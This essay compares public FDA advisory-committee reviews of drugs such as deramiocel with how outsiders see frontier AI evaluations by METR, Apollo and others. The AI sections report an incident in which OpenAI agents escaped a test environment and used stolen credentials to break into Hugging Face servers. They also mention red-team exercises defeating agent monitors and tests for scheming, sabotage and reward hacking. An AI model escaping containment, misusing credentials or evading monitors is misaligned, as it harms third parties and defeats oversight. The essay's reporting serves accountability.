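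The FDA reviewed deramiocel twice, first without a committee meeting and then with one. KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* reported that Vinay Prasad, an FDA official, cancelled a committee meeting on the therapy planned for July 2025. The agency then refused the therapy and later published its letter, and Capricor published a reply. Reshma Ramachandran, a health researcher at Yale, thought a public meeting would have been calmer. The meeting a year later was not calm, by most accounts, but it gave outsiders much more information than the two opposing letters had.

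In its briefing document, the FDA said that Capricor's main trial, HOPE-3, had missed its planned goals for both arm function and the heart's pumping ability. Capricor changed its analysis plan at least twice after the placebo-controlled part had ended and everyone had moved to deramiocel. The changes included how it defined those goals and how it treated some missing data. The FDA had not agreed to the final version. Allergic-type reactions were more common on deramiocel (42%) than on placebo (15%), so patients and doctors might have guessed who was receiving the drug.

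pharmaphorum's *FDA follows experts' advice and blocks Capricor DMD therapy* (2026) describes two of the changes. Capricor had replaced a direct measure of the heart's pumping ability with a ranking of patients, and scores on a 42-point test of arm function with percentage changes. Committee members said this made the results harder to interpret. AJMC (2026) quoted Janet Wittes, an expert in randomised trials who voted no, as calling the results "very fragile". Capricor maintained that the trial had met its primary goal. A reader of the package could see how both sides arrived at their claims, since the answer depended on which version of the plan one used.

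After losing the vote, Capricor sent the FDA two-year results and asked it to consider a use centred on arm function. The agency extended its review by three months, CGTLive (2026) reported, and then refused the therapy on 20 November. It had less need to consult the committee again than it had with aducanumab. Members had already been asked to discuss arm function, and the new results came from a period in which every patient took deramiocel, so they could not make up for a failed comparison with placebo.

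Wu reported that the FDA publicly alleged data integrity violations, including breaches of the trial's blinding procedures and after-the-fact changes to the analysis. The accusation was harsher than anything in the briefing document's executive summary, but much of its substance had been public since July. FDA staff had already written in the briefing document that Capricor did not follow its own blinding plan when it changed the analysis.

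Corbit (2026) reported in *A Letter That Never Arrived* that Capricor disputes the FDA's account of the refusal and intends to pursue every available path to approval. If the company can show that it acted properly, the FDA will have to answer for its accusation. Capricor would still need better evidence that deramiocel works, because the members who voted no objected to the results and the changed measures, and those objections did not depend on anyone having broken the rules.

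## The FDA's choice whether to hold a meeting

The FDA chose to cancel the committee meeting planned for its first review of deramiocel and chose to hold one during the second. Every briefing package depends on a choice like this, because FACA requires the agency to publish what it gives a committee but doesn't require it to convene one. Without a meeting, outsiders usually see no staff analysis until the FDA has decided on the application.

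### Refer or explain

The law comes close to requiring a meeting for drugs whose active ingredient the FDA has never approved. Under section 505(s) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2007, the agency must either refer such a drug to a committee before approving it or summarise, in the letter announcing its decision, why it did not.

The second option, explaining why it did not refer a drug, leaves the FDA almost free to choose whether to hold a meeting. The Act does not define an adequate reason, and the FDA gives its explanation with its decision on the drug, too late for anyone to argue for a meeting. *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased* (Craven, 2022) describes an earlier paper by Joseph Daval and colleagues, which found that the agency had given only a "broad rationale" for not referring drugs. Daval and colleagues wanted the FDA to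 publish criteria so that the public could compare each choice with a standard set in advance.

KFF Health News reported that the FDA turns to committees mainly for important new types of medicine and for difficult decisions, such as when many people want a product that may have limited value. Yale researcher Reshma Ramachandran added that the agency often asks them to help settle disagreements among its staff. These are good reasons to hold a meeting, but the FDA follows them by custom, and officials can stop doing so without changing any rule.

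### Fewer meetings

The FDA's drug committees held 50 meetings in 2012 and 18 in each of 2020 and 2021, according to the study of votes by Daval and colleagues. Meetings about a first approval fell from 26 in 2012 to eight in 2021. The researchers counted one 2021 meeting on cancer drugs as six because members took six separate votes, so the committees met at most 13 times that year.

The share of new drugs that went to a committee before approval fell further, from over half in 2010 to 6% in 2021. Craven reported that committees reviewed 114 of the 482 new drugs (24%) that the FDA approved over the whole period. These figures leave out drugs that the agency refused, so they do not measure how often it consulted a committee across all applications.

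Daval and colleagues could not establish why the FDA held so few meetings. They suggested that the agency might have become more selective, might want to avoid the work of preparing for meetings, or might rely more on its own reviewers and on industry experts. The pandemic probably disrupted some meetings, but it is a weak explanation for the low numbers because committees could meet online, as the aducanumab committee did.

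Later counts use different methods and do not continue the same series.

| Source of the count | Period | Meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Daval and colleagues, drug committees | 2012 | 50 |
| Same | 2020 | 18 |
| Same | 2021 | 18 |
| Jefferies, cited by BioSpace | 2020 | 5 |
| Same | 2021 to 2024 | 12 a year on average |
| Same | 2025 | 7 |
| KFF Health News | Late January to September 2024 | 22 |
| Same | Late January to September 2025 | 7 |

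Jefferies counted five meetings in 2020, while Daval and colleagues counted 18, so joining the two series would show a collapse that never happened. Comparisons within each count are safer, and both of the later counts show a sharp drop in 2025. Jefferies counted seven meetings that year, and its analysts noted in January 2026 that there had been no new ones since August.

Some committees kept meeting. RAPS reported in November 2025 that the digital health committee had just met to discuss therapy chatbots, and that a device panel was due to consider a heart implant in December.

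### The proposal to end product meetings

George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, gave a reason for the decline in September 2025. He told two audiences that the agency "would like to get away" from asking panels to examine and vote on individual drugs. KFF Health News quoted him as saying that the meetings were "a tremendous amount of work for the company and for the FDA". He said their main use was to let the public see how the agency worked, and argued that the complete response letters the FDA had just begun to publish made them redundant.

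Tidmarsh wanted to keep the committees but have them advise on questions that affect many companies, such as what a trial in Duchenne muscular dystrophy ought to measure. Early agreement on measures might spare the FDA and a sponsor a long argument after the results are in. But a general meeting cannot reveal that a particular sponsor changed its analysis plan late in a trial, which was one of the FDA's complaints about deramiocel. General meetings had also become rare well before his proposal. Daval and colleagues counted 14 drug meetings without a regulatory vote in 2011, many on subjects such as trial design, and only one in 2021.

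Robert Califf, who had twice led the agency, found the reasoning "hard to follow". He told KFF Health News that FDA staff benefit from hearing other experts before they make a final decision, and that the public benefits from hearing the different views. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, pointed out that an outside expert may ask something that neither the company nor the agency had thought of. Califf's support for the meetings carries some weight because he disagreed with committees while in office and once suggested that they might do better to deliberate without voting.

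The drug industry's trade association also called the committees an important resource. Its praise is better evidence of the meetings' value than praise from observers, because its members do much of the work that Tidmarsh wanted to avoid.

Genevieve Kanter, a professor of public policy at the University of Southern California, had a less charitable explanation, that the FDA might be trying to escape accountability to outsiders. She had no direct evidence for this. Still, Marty Makary, the commissioner at the time, had changed his view of the committees since taking office. In 2022, as a critic of the agency, he had called it "a slap in the face to science" to approve Covid boosters for adolescents without consulting the FDA's vaccine committee.

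Tidmarsh appeared to retreat from his proposal in an interview with Endpoints News, according to BioSpace. He left the FDA in early November amid an inquiry into his personal conduct, though RAPS reported that he disputed having resigned. His departure had no evident connection with the committees. The analysts at Jefferies still treated the plan as a decision already in force, and thought it largely explained why the FDA had announced no new drug meetings.

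### What a rejection letter can replace

A complete response letter and a committee meeting both show the public what the FDA thinks is wrong with a drug, but otherwise have little in common.

| | Committee meeting | Complete response letter |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before the decision | After it |
| Products | Any that the FDA selects, including ones it later approves | Only those it refuses |
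| Sponsor's case | In the sponsor's own document and presentation | None |
| Outside judgement | Members' questions, votes and reasons | None |
| Public participation | Written comments and an open hearing | None |
| Agency's final reasons | Not yet decided | Yes |

The strongest objection to Tidmarsh's argument is that the FDA sends rejection letters only when it refuses a drug. Aducanumab never received one because the FDA approved it. If the agency had relied on letters alone, outsiders could not have read the statisticians' objections until after the approval, and no committee would have voted on the evidence. The same applies to Moderna's flu vaccine, where unexplained deaths became public in time for committee members to discuss them.

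Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, compared a rejection letter with a meeting, at which the agency in effect says "we'd love your input before we decide". The letter comes after the decision, so a doctor who reads it may learn something useful about the drug but can no longer influence the outcome. The sponsor can publish a reply, as Capricor did in 2025, but no independent expert then questions both sides in public.

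Letters have advantages over briefing documents. The FDA could publish one for every refusal, including refusals of the many drugs that never go to a committee. A letter also states the agency's conclusions, rather than concerns that staff may later drop, and can include manufacturing faults that a committee seldom discusses.

The letters also disclose important information that companies leave out of their announcements. Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response* summarises a 2015 analysis in which FDA researchers compared 61 letters with the sponsors' press releases. The releases contained only 93 of the 687 reasons the agency gave (14%). The FDA stated in July 2025 that when it had called for a new trial, companies failed to disclose this about 40% of the time. The letters are therefore a large improvement on press releases, but they work better as a supplement to committee meetings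 than as a substitute.

### Letters that stop and start

The first batch of complete response letters disclosed less new information than its size suggested. In July 2025 the FDA put more than 200 of them in a searchable database. All the letters concerned drugs that the agency approved after sending them, and Eglovitch (2025) noted in *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort* that most were already public in the drugs' approval packages.

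The second batch, released in September, was a bigger change. It contained 89 unpublished letters from 2024 onwards about applications that were still pending or that sponsors had withdrawn, and FDA promised to publish future letters promptly. BioSpace's *FDA Drops Another Cache of Heavily Redacted Rejection Letters* reports that many of the 89 letters were heavily redacted or repeated what was already known. But they finally covered drugs that doctors could not otherwise read about.

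In April 2026 the law firm Covington & Burling petitioned the FDA on behalf of an unnamed drug company. The firm asked the agency to stop publishing drug rejection letters immediately, called the practice unlawful and listed confidential passages that the FDA had failed to black out. The agency stopped that month. Fierce Pharma's *FDA halts release of new drug rejection letters* reported that the health department confirmed this only in July, when it told Fierce Biotech that the pause was temporary.

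Days later the FDA resumed releasing the letters. Fierce Biotech counted 14 new ones, the oldest dated 23 April. BioCentury's *FDA resumes CRL releases, citing ‘commitment to transparency’* (2026) counted 16 and quoted a department spokesperson on the administration's "steadfast commitment to transparency".

That commitment may have lasted about four months. On 12 November, Liu (2026) reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that publication seemed to have stopped again. In July the department had said that the FDA considers legal requirements and stakeholder feedback when it changes its processes, and that the agency would keep "refining its approach", which gives little indication of what will happen next. On 24 November HHS (2026) opened Radical Transparency, a website for searching tens of thousands of government records.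 The search tool is welcome, but it does not provide access to letters the FDA has not released.

The petitioner's legal case is not frivolous. Eva Temkin, a lawyer who used to work at the FDA, argued that publishing letters about unapproved drugs breaks the agency's own regulations and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make and change rules (Eglovitch (2026), in *Expert*). The FDA had long treated such letters as exempt from disclosure. It reversed that position without publishing a notice in the Federal Register or requesting comments (Dickos and Butler (2026), in *CRL Release Update*).

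FACA requires the FDA to release briefing packages. Officials can decide not to hold a meeting, but once they hold one, they cannot lawfully keep the whole package secret.

The package calendar would also address one of the industry's fairer complaints. Capricor said the FDA published its letter to the company without warning, and the petition asked for advance notice and a chance to contest redactions. Sponsors already get both for briefing documents. The FDA could use a shortened version of that process for letters, though this would take staff time. Scott Gottlieb, a former commissioner, said he decided against publishing letters because of the labour needed to redact them, not because companies objected.

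To secure the policy, the agency plans a rule that would widen the Commissioner's power to release letters and end the presumption that an application's existence is confidential. In April, Makary also asked Congress for explicit authority. Until one of these efforts succeeds, the FDA can stop releasing letters, the supposed replacement for committee meetings, as easily as it dropped the meetings.

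### Panels outside the open-meetings law

Makary partly replaced the committees with "expert panels". In the summer of 2025 the FDA held one on hormone therapy for menopause and another on the use of a common class of antidepressants during pregnancy. FDA officials maintain that FACA does not cover these panels.

General federal rules on advisory committees exempt meetings at which officials seek advice from individuals rather than from the group. The FDA may have this exemption in mind. If so, its panels can hardly hold formal votes, because a vote is the clearest form of group advice. Without a vote, outsiders can't compare the agency's later action with the majority's view, and officials can choose which advice to follow.

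Committee members usually go through public recruitment and conflict screening, but the FDA handpicked the panellists, whom KFF Health News described as scientists who supported Makary's views. Makary had wanted to remove the prominent warning on hormone therapy. Diana Zuckerman, who leads the National Center for Health Research and attended the hormone therapy panel, said he had filled it with people who agreed with him. She also said the agency had called the panel hastily and given the public no chance to review the discussion materials or comment on them.

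Zuckerman is a longstanding critic of the FDA, but BioSpace reported that medical experts also found both panels one-sided. An agency may consult people informally, and a quick discussion can be a sensible way to gather ideas. But it is misleading for officials to present a group they have chosen as an independent review.

This can happen with formal committees too, as the peptide votes showed. But because the peptide committee fell under FACA, the public could read the agency scientists' objections beforehand, and reporters could show which members had produced the result. Nobody outside the FDA could have done the same for the hormone therapy panel.

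### The return of product meetings

The FDA resumed meetings on individual products in 2026. In June and July its committees reviewed Moderna's flu vaccine, Capricor's deramiocel and Replimune's melanoma treatment, as well as the peptides.

Makary's departure in May does not seem to explain the flu vaccine meeting. If the agency kept to its usual schedule, it notified Moderna of the 18 June meeting at the beginning of April, while he was still in charge. None of the three products belonged to the drug centre that Tidmarsh had run, so these meetings do not show that the centre had changed its position.

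By the autumn the FDA was describing its committees very differently. FDA (2026) announced a national recruitment drive on 30 September and called the committees "a cornerstone" of its regulatory process. It published two Federal Register notices, one seeking scientific and technical members for every committee with a current or expected vacancy, and the other seeking consumer representatives. The openings ranged from cancer and heart medicine to genetics and medical devices. Kyle Diamantas, then acting commissioner, praised the members' "independent expertise and rigorous scrutiny".

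A larger pool of vetted experts should make it less likely that a committee lacks the right temporary members, as the cancer committee reportedly did in May 2025. But the announcement did not commit the FDA to any particular number of meetings, so even a fully staffed committee may not meet.

It is also unclear how long the new attitude will last. Gardner (2026), in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*, reported on 1 December that the agency had another acting commissioner, and that some analysts expected it to have no permanent one for the rest of President Trump's term.

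### Is a meeting worth the work?

Tidmarsh was right that meetings take a lot of work. FDA reviewers have to write a second account of an application they are already reviewing, check redactions, prepare presentations and answer questions in public, often close to a deadline. The agency is less able to do this work than it once was. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported more than 1,000 vacancies in November.

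Committees also agree with the FDA most of the time. Craven reported that 104 of the 114 approved drugs that committees reviewed from 2010 to 2021 had received a favourable vote, though this sample leaves out the drugs that a committee helped to stop. Taking months to confirm a decision may be hard to justify when staff are short, but a meeting can change the conditions of an approval, or what doctors know about a drug's risks, even if it doesn't change the decision.

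The FDA would not need to take every drug to a committee. It approved about 40 new drugs a year over that period, so sending a quarter of them, roughly the average share for the twelve years, would mean about ten meetings a year. It should choose the drugs for which an independent opinion is most likely to matter, such as when its own reviewers disagree or when the main trial missed its goal. Aducanumab would have qualified on both counts. The FDA could decide without a meeting on a drug with a large, undisputed benefit and familiar side effects.

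For drugs in between, the agency could publish a summary of the staff's concerns and the sponsor's reply before deciding, without holding a meeting. The public would lose the committee members' questions and judgement but keep much of the briefing package. The summary would still need redaction, and the FDA might have to change its confidentiality rule to publish such summaries routinely. The agency would avoid the work of presentations, travel and recruiting a panel. Califf's idea of a meeting without a vote would preserve more for the public but save hardly any work.

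However many meetings the FDA holds, it should not be able to skip one because it expects an unwelcome answer. Critics already have reason to suspect it of doing so. In 2021 its vaccine committee declined to endorse a third dose of Pfizer's Covid vaccine for the general population. Daval and colleagues recount that the agency authorised that dose a few months later without asking the committee again. New data may have justified the decision, but the public had no published standard by which to judge the choice not to hold a meeting. Congress could require the FDA to publish one when it renews the law on drug companies' review fees, which it is expected to do by the end of September 2027.

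## What outsiders can now see of frontier AI evaluations

In the United States, no agency has to approve an AI model before its developer releases it. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic evaluate their frontier models (the most capable models at the time) and decide themselves whether the results allow a release. These evaluations check whether a model has dangerous abilities or tendencies, or whether its safeguards work. For GPT-5, for example, OpenAI had outside groups test how well the model could work alone on long tasks, deceive or evade its overseers, plan laboratory work and attack computer systems.

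Outsiders can learn about such tests from several sources. The table begins with those that the developer controls most.

| Source | Who writes it | When it appears | What it offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Developer | At a model's release | The model's abilities, tests and safeguards, sometimes with outside evaluators' results |
| Risk report | Developer | Periodically | An argument about how large each risk is, covering several models |
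| Evaluator's report | Outside evaluator | Before or after release | The evaluator's own tests, or a critique of the developer's report |
| Embedded assessment | Outside evaluator working inside the company | After the company has checked it for confidential material | Conclusions, with the evidence that the company allows |
| Government test | Government institute or developer | When one of them chooses | Sometimes results, sometimes only a description of the test |

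### System cards and risk reports

A system card resembles the sponsor's half of a briefing package because the developer writes it, though outside groups may contribute. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists the group's contribution to the card for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, dated 9 July 2026. Apollo tested the model for strategic deception, sabotage and scheming, in which a model hides what it is doing while it pursues a goal. It compared the model with other recent OpenAI models and with versions saved before release. Readers of the card therefore get some results from outside the company. But Apollo tested only for these risks, whereas FDA staff review a sponsor's whole application.

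Readers can't easily tell from a developer's document alone what the developer left out. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 is an exception because an outside evaluator read both the public version and a fuller private one.

Anthropic's risk report covers, for each type of risk, the relevant models' abilities and behaviour, the safeguards and the remaining danger, according to Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*. One test measures how far a model could substitute for the company's own researchers. An unreleased model, identified only as Model 2, scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. This disclosure is valuable because a company can use a model in its own research without ever selling it. But Mowshowitz could only guess why Anthropic had held Model 2 back, suggesting that it might be specialised for internal work, too dangerous to release,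 or likely to help competitors.

Companies test whether their models can automate AI research because a developer with that ability could build more powerful models faster than people can check them. In the public report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible.

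METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had read both the public and private versions. From the private figures, it calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and it suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two". METR was right, because a reader could easily have taken the public statement, though accurate, to mean 1.3 or 1.5. A sponsor can also describe a borderline result as favourably as possible, but the FDA's briefing document usually gives the actual number.

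### Reports by outside evaluators

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the closest thing in AI to the FDA staff's half of a briefing package. METR (2026) reviewed the unredacted text of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. It summarised Anthropic's case and the redactions in the public version, then gave its own assessment.

METR was willing to disagree with Anthropic in a later review. In a risk report dated February 2026, Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable model, automating research. METR (2026) replied on 8 May that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. This criticism is different from calling the risk high, just as FDA staff can find a trial unconvincing without believing that the drug doesn't work.

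The review also drew on evidence that the public could not see. METR had a version of the report that included five passages missing from the public one, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. It tried to mark each place where this evidence affected its conclusions, so that readers could see which ones depended on material they could not check.

Evaluators sometimes report on several companies at once. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined the most capable internal models of several developers, including their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public information could appear in the public one. It designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals rather than at each release.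 This schedule suits a technology that companies use internally first, but it doesn't require a report to be ready when a particular model comes out.

Some tests examine a company's defences rather than a model. METR lists two three-week exercises in which its staff tried to defeat the systems that monitor a company's own AI agents. One was at Anthropic, with a report published in March 2026, and the other was at OpenAI, with a report published in October. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. An employee of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, took part in the OpenAI exercise.

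Government institutes can get deep access too. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes of those safeguards, versions of models with some restrictions removed, and the chains of thought of the models that watch for misuse. OpenAI also switched off some protections for the testers. This kind of access lets testers check whether each safeguard would hold if another failed, which ordinary users could not easily do. However, readers cannot learn how well the safeguards performed from a public description of the access.

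### Six evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that METR staff had begun to receive this access. Anthropic argued that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Instead, evaluators would see the information and publish their evidence and conclusions.

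*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic had six independent evaluators and could not veto their findings. The company can still require what it describes as narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

METR published a report three weeks later. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

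The evaluators concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times. Their main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

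When METR included other developers' models in the calculation, the factor fell to 1.4. METR said this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to such tests than its rivals' models. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and called that judgement substantially uncertain.

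Readers can see the estimate, its uncertainty and some reasons to doubt it, but little of what persuaded METR. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions, disclose that there were redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

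These redactions don't look narrow. METR had started work two months before Anthropic announced the scheme, so an earlier agreement may have governed it, but the result is still a bad sign for how much evidence the public can expect. Anthropic said it removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a stronger reason than a sponsor's usual claim about competition, because faster progress elsewhere could increase the danger. It is also a convenient reason for a company competing with those developers, and outsiders cannot tell whether a summary would have helped rivals much.

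METR's table is a good partial remedy because it shows readers how much is missing, as an FDA redaction does when it shows the number of missing pages. But under the FDA's rules, summaries of safety results are generally public, and mostly the raw data are not. At Anthropic, even summaries of some of the most important evidence were not public.

### Four groups inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November. It named four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies how models work internally. These outside evaluators will have access inside the company, under an agreed scope, to examine the models' alignment (whether the models behave as intended), safeguards and monitoring. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

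Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the longer of two pilots whose details are public. Six staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the methods people use to control them or their successors. They will look at whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

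Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce staff will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task properly. They may examine selected tests, many records of earlier runs, and a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally.

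OpenAI approves the individual staff members and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It takes no payment, controls the text of its report and can disclose whether restrictions affected its conclusions. It may escalate a dispute over redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the complete report.

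The most important restriction is that Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. An FDA briefing package is valuable largely because it covers products that are not yet on the market. In the Transluce pilot, by contrast, if the assessors found something alarming in an unreleased model, the board committee would learn of it but the public would not.

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the scheme did not meet the pledge Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made on 12 September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four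 groups seemed able to talk to employees. She said staff help evaluators find their blind spots.

OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expected to deepen the relationships. Transluce plans a fuller assessment in early 2027. As of early December, the four groups appeared to have published no findings under the new agreements, so it is too early to judge how OpenAI will use its power to redact.

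### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators who want to interview staff also depend on what employees think they are allowed to say. This issue became a public dispute in October 2026, after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

The dismissals of OpenAI safety researchers followed an incident that OpenAI revealed in July, in which a group of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October and linked them to an allegation that the researchers had shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

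OpenAI and the three safety researchers it fired give different accounts of the dismissals. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said he was told only that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter of 8 October to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three researchers denied mishandling sensitive information and said Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its commercial interests.

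Outsiders cannot settle this, because OpenAI has not said what the researchers disclosed or which rule they broke. A company that opens its systems to evaluators needs to control confidential material, and an employee can break a reasonable rule with good motives. But even if OpenAI was right about all three, other employees could not learn from its public statement what they may safely tell an evaluator. The researchers wrote that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

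The terms announced in November are clearer but give OpenAI more control over these conversations. NPR reported that Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. Its assessors must involve the company before discussing anything of substance with anyone else who approaches them. OpenAI said that assessors can ask to speak to more people and can get statements from the company about things they have learned informally. The rules give employees who follow them some protection against later accusations of leaking, but much less to an employee who wants to report a problem without the company knowing, who may be the person an evaluator most needs to hear from.

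### How the schemes compare with a briefing package

| | FDA briefing package | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewer? | The FDA | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves Transluce's individual staff |
| Who decides redactions? | The FDA, though the sponsor can sue | Anthropic, though METR can disclose that it made them | OpenAI, though Transluce can appeal to a board committee |
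| Does a critique appear beside the developer's case? | Yes | No, METR publishes separately | No, assessors publish separately |
| Does it appear before release? | Yes, when the FDA holds a meeting on a new product | Not required | Not required, and Transluce may report only on released models |
| Must anyone answer questions in public? | The sponsor and FDA staff usually do, at the meeting | No | No |

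The choice of reviewer affects the other four points. An evaluator invited by a company must consider whether a harsh report will keep it from being invited again, even if it is unpaid. METR's reviews show that an invited evaluator can still be critical, but METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the first part of 2026. A smaller group might find it harder to risk losing access.

The problem is worse when a developer pays its evaluator. Anthropic has also engaged the consulting firm Accenture, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, although Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better. Drug companies also pay fees towards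 the FDA's reviews, but they cannot replace reviewers they dislike.

Both AI companies decide what counts as confidential in a report about themselves. A sponsor has to persuade the FDA that material is confidential, and the agency can publish it over the sponsor's objection unless a court intervenes. The evaluators have the right to say that something is missing. This puts some pressure on the companies, because a report with most of its evidence removed is embarrassing, but readers still do not see that evidence.

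Timing may be easier to fix. METR's two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report appeared on 20 October and 5 November, two to three months after the report. A reader in August would not have known that an evaluator thought the research figure misleading. But METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, 13 days before the date Apollo gives for the system card. Evaluators can therefore publish at least a summary early when a company gives them access in time.

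The embedded schemes give evaluators more access than the FDA's process gives advisory committee members. Committee members work from documents and presentations, while METR's staff spent weeks inside Anthropic, questioned employees and analysed internal data, so they could look for problems that nobody had written down. But the public cannot watch these interviews, and no outside expert can put follow-up questions to the company and the evaluator together.

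Evaluators sometimes give evidence in public. METR's president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony to the US Senate on 30 September about the Hugging Face incident and other risks from AI agents, and Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, has also testified there. But senators choose when to hold a hearing and what to ask about, and no hearing is required before a company releases a model. Amgen and the FDA had to defend their differing accounts of Amgen's sotorasib trial in front of the same panel. Anthropic and METR also described the same research speed-up differently, but they haven't had to defend their accounts in that way.

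## How a public expert panel on frontier AI evaluations could work

People who want the government to review AI as the FDA reviews drugs have mostly borrowed the agency's power to refuse a product and left out its public committees. Under Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), one of the more detailed early plans, a company would need a regulator's authorisation before training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. During training, the regulator would list its requirements for release and the company would plan experiments to meet each one. The regulator would then check the results and set the conditions for release. Salvador based this scheme mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, and the plan's summary gives tasks only to the regulator and the company.

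In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell doubted that drug-style approval would suit AI if governments copied it unchanged. They thought, for example, that the product was hard to define and that some of the harms were too uncertain to be assigned reliable probabilities.

More recent proposals concentrate on who tests the models. In September 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and allied organisations, including Public Citizen, wrote to Senate leaders asking for mandatory evaluations that are "substantive, transparent, and independent". They did not ask for public panels. In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an outline for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He listed five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that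 improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. The list does not include a public meeting at which experts question a developer and its evaluator.

A regulator with the power to approve models would not necessarily hold such meetings. The FDA had approved drugs for decades before Public Citizen's lawsuit made its drug centre publish briefing packages. Anyone who wants public review of AI evaluations will have to ask for it separately from approval power.

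### Europe's scientific panel

The European Union already has an official expert panel, created under its AI Act. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of 60 experts on 1 June, for two-year terms. They focus on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, and advise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises those models. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, their main tasks include advising on how to classify and evaluate models and alerting the office to systemic (very large-scale) risks.

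The power to raise an alert may be the most useful part of the design. If the experts suspect that a model poses a concrete risk, they can send the AI Office a "qualified alert". The office then has two weeks to decide whether to act, according to Stieffatre's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. An FDA committee, by contrast, usually has to wait for the agency to bring it a question.

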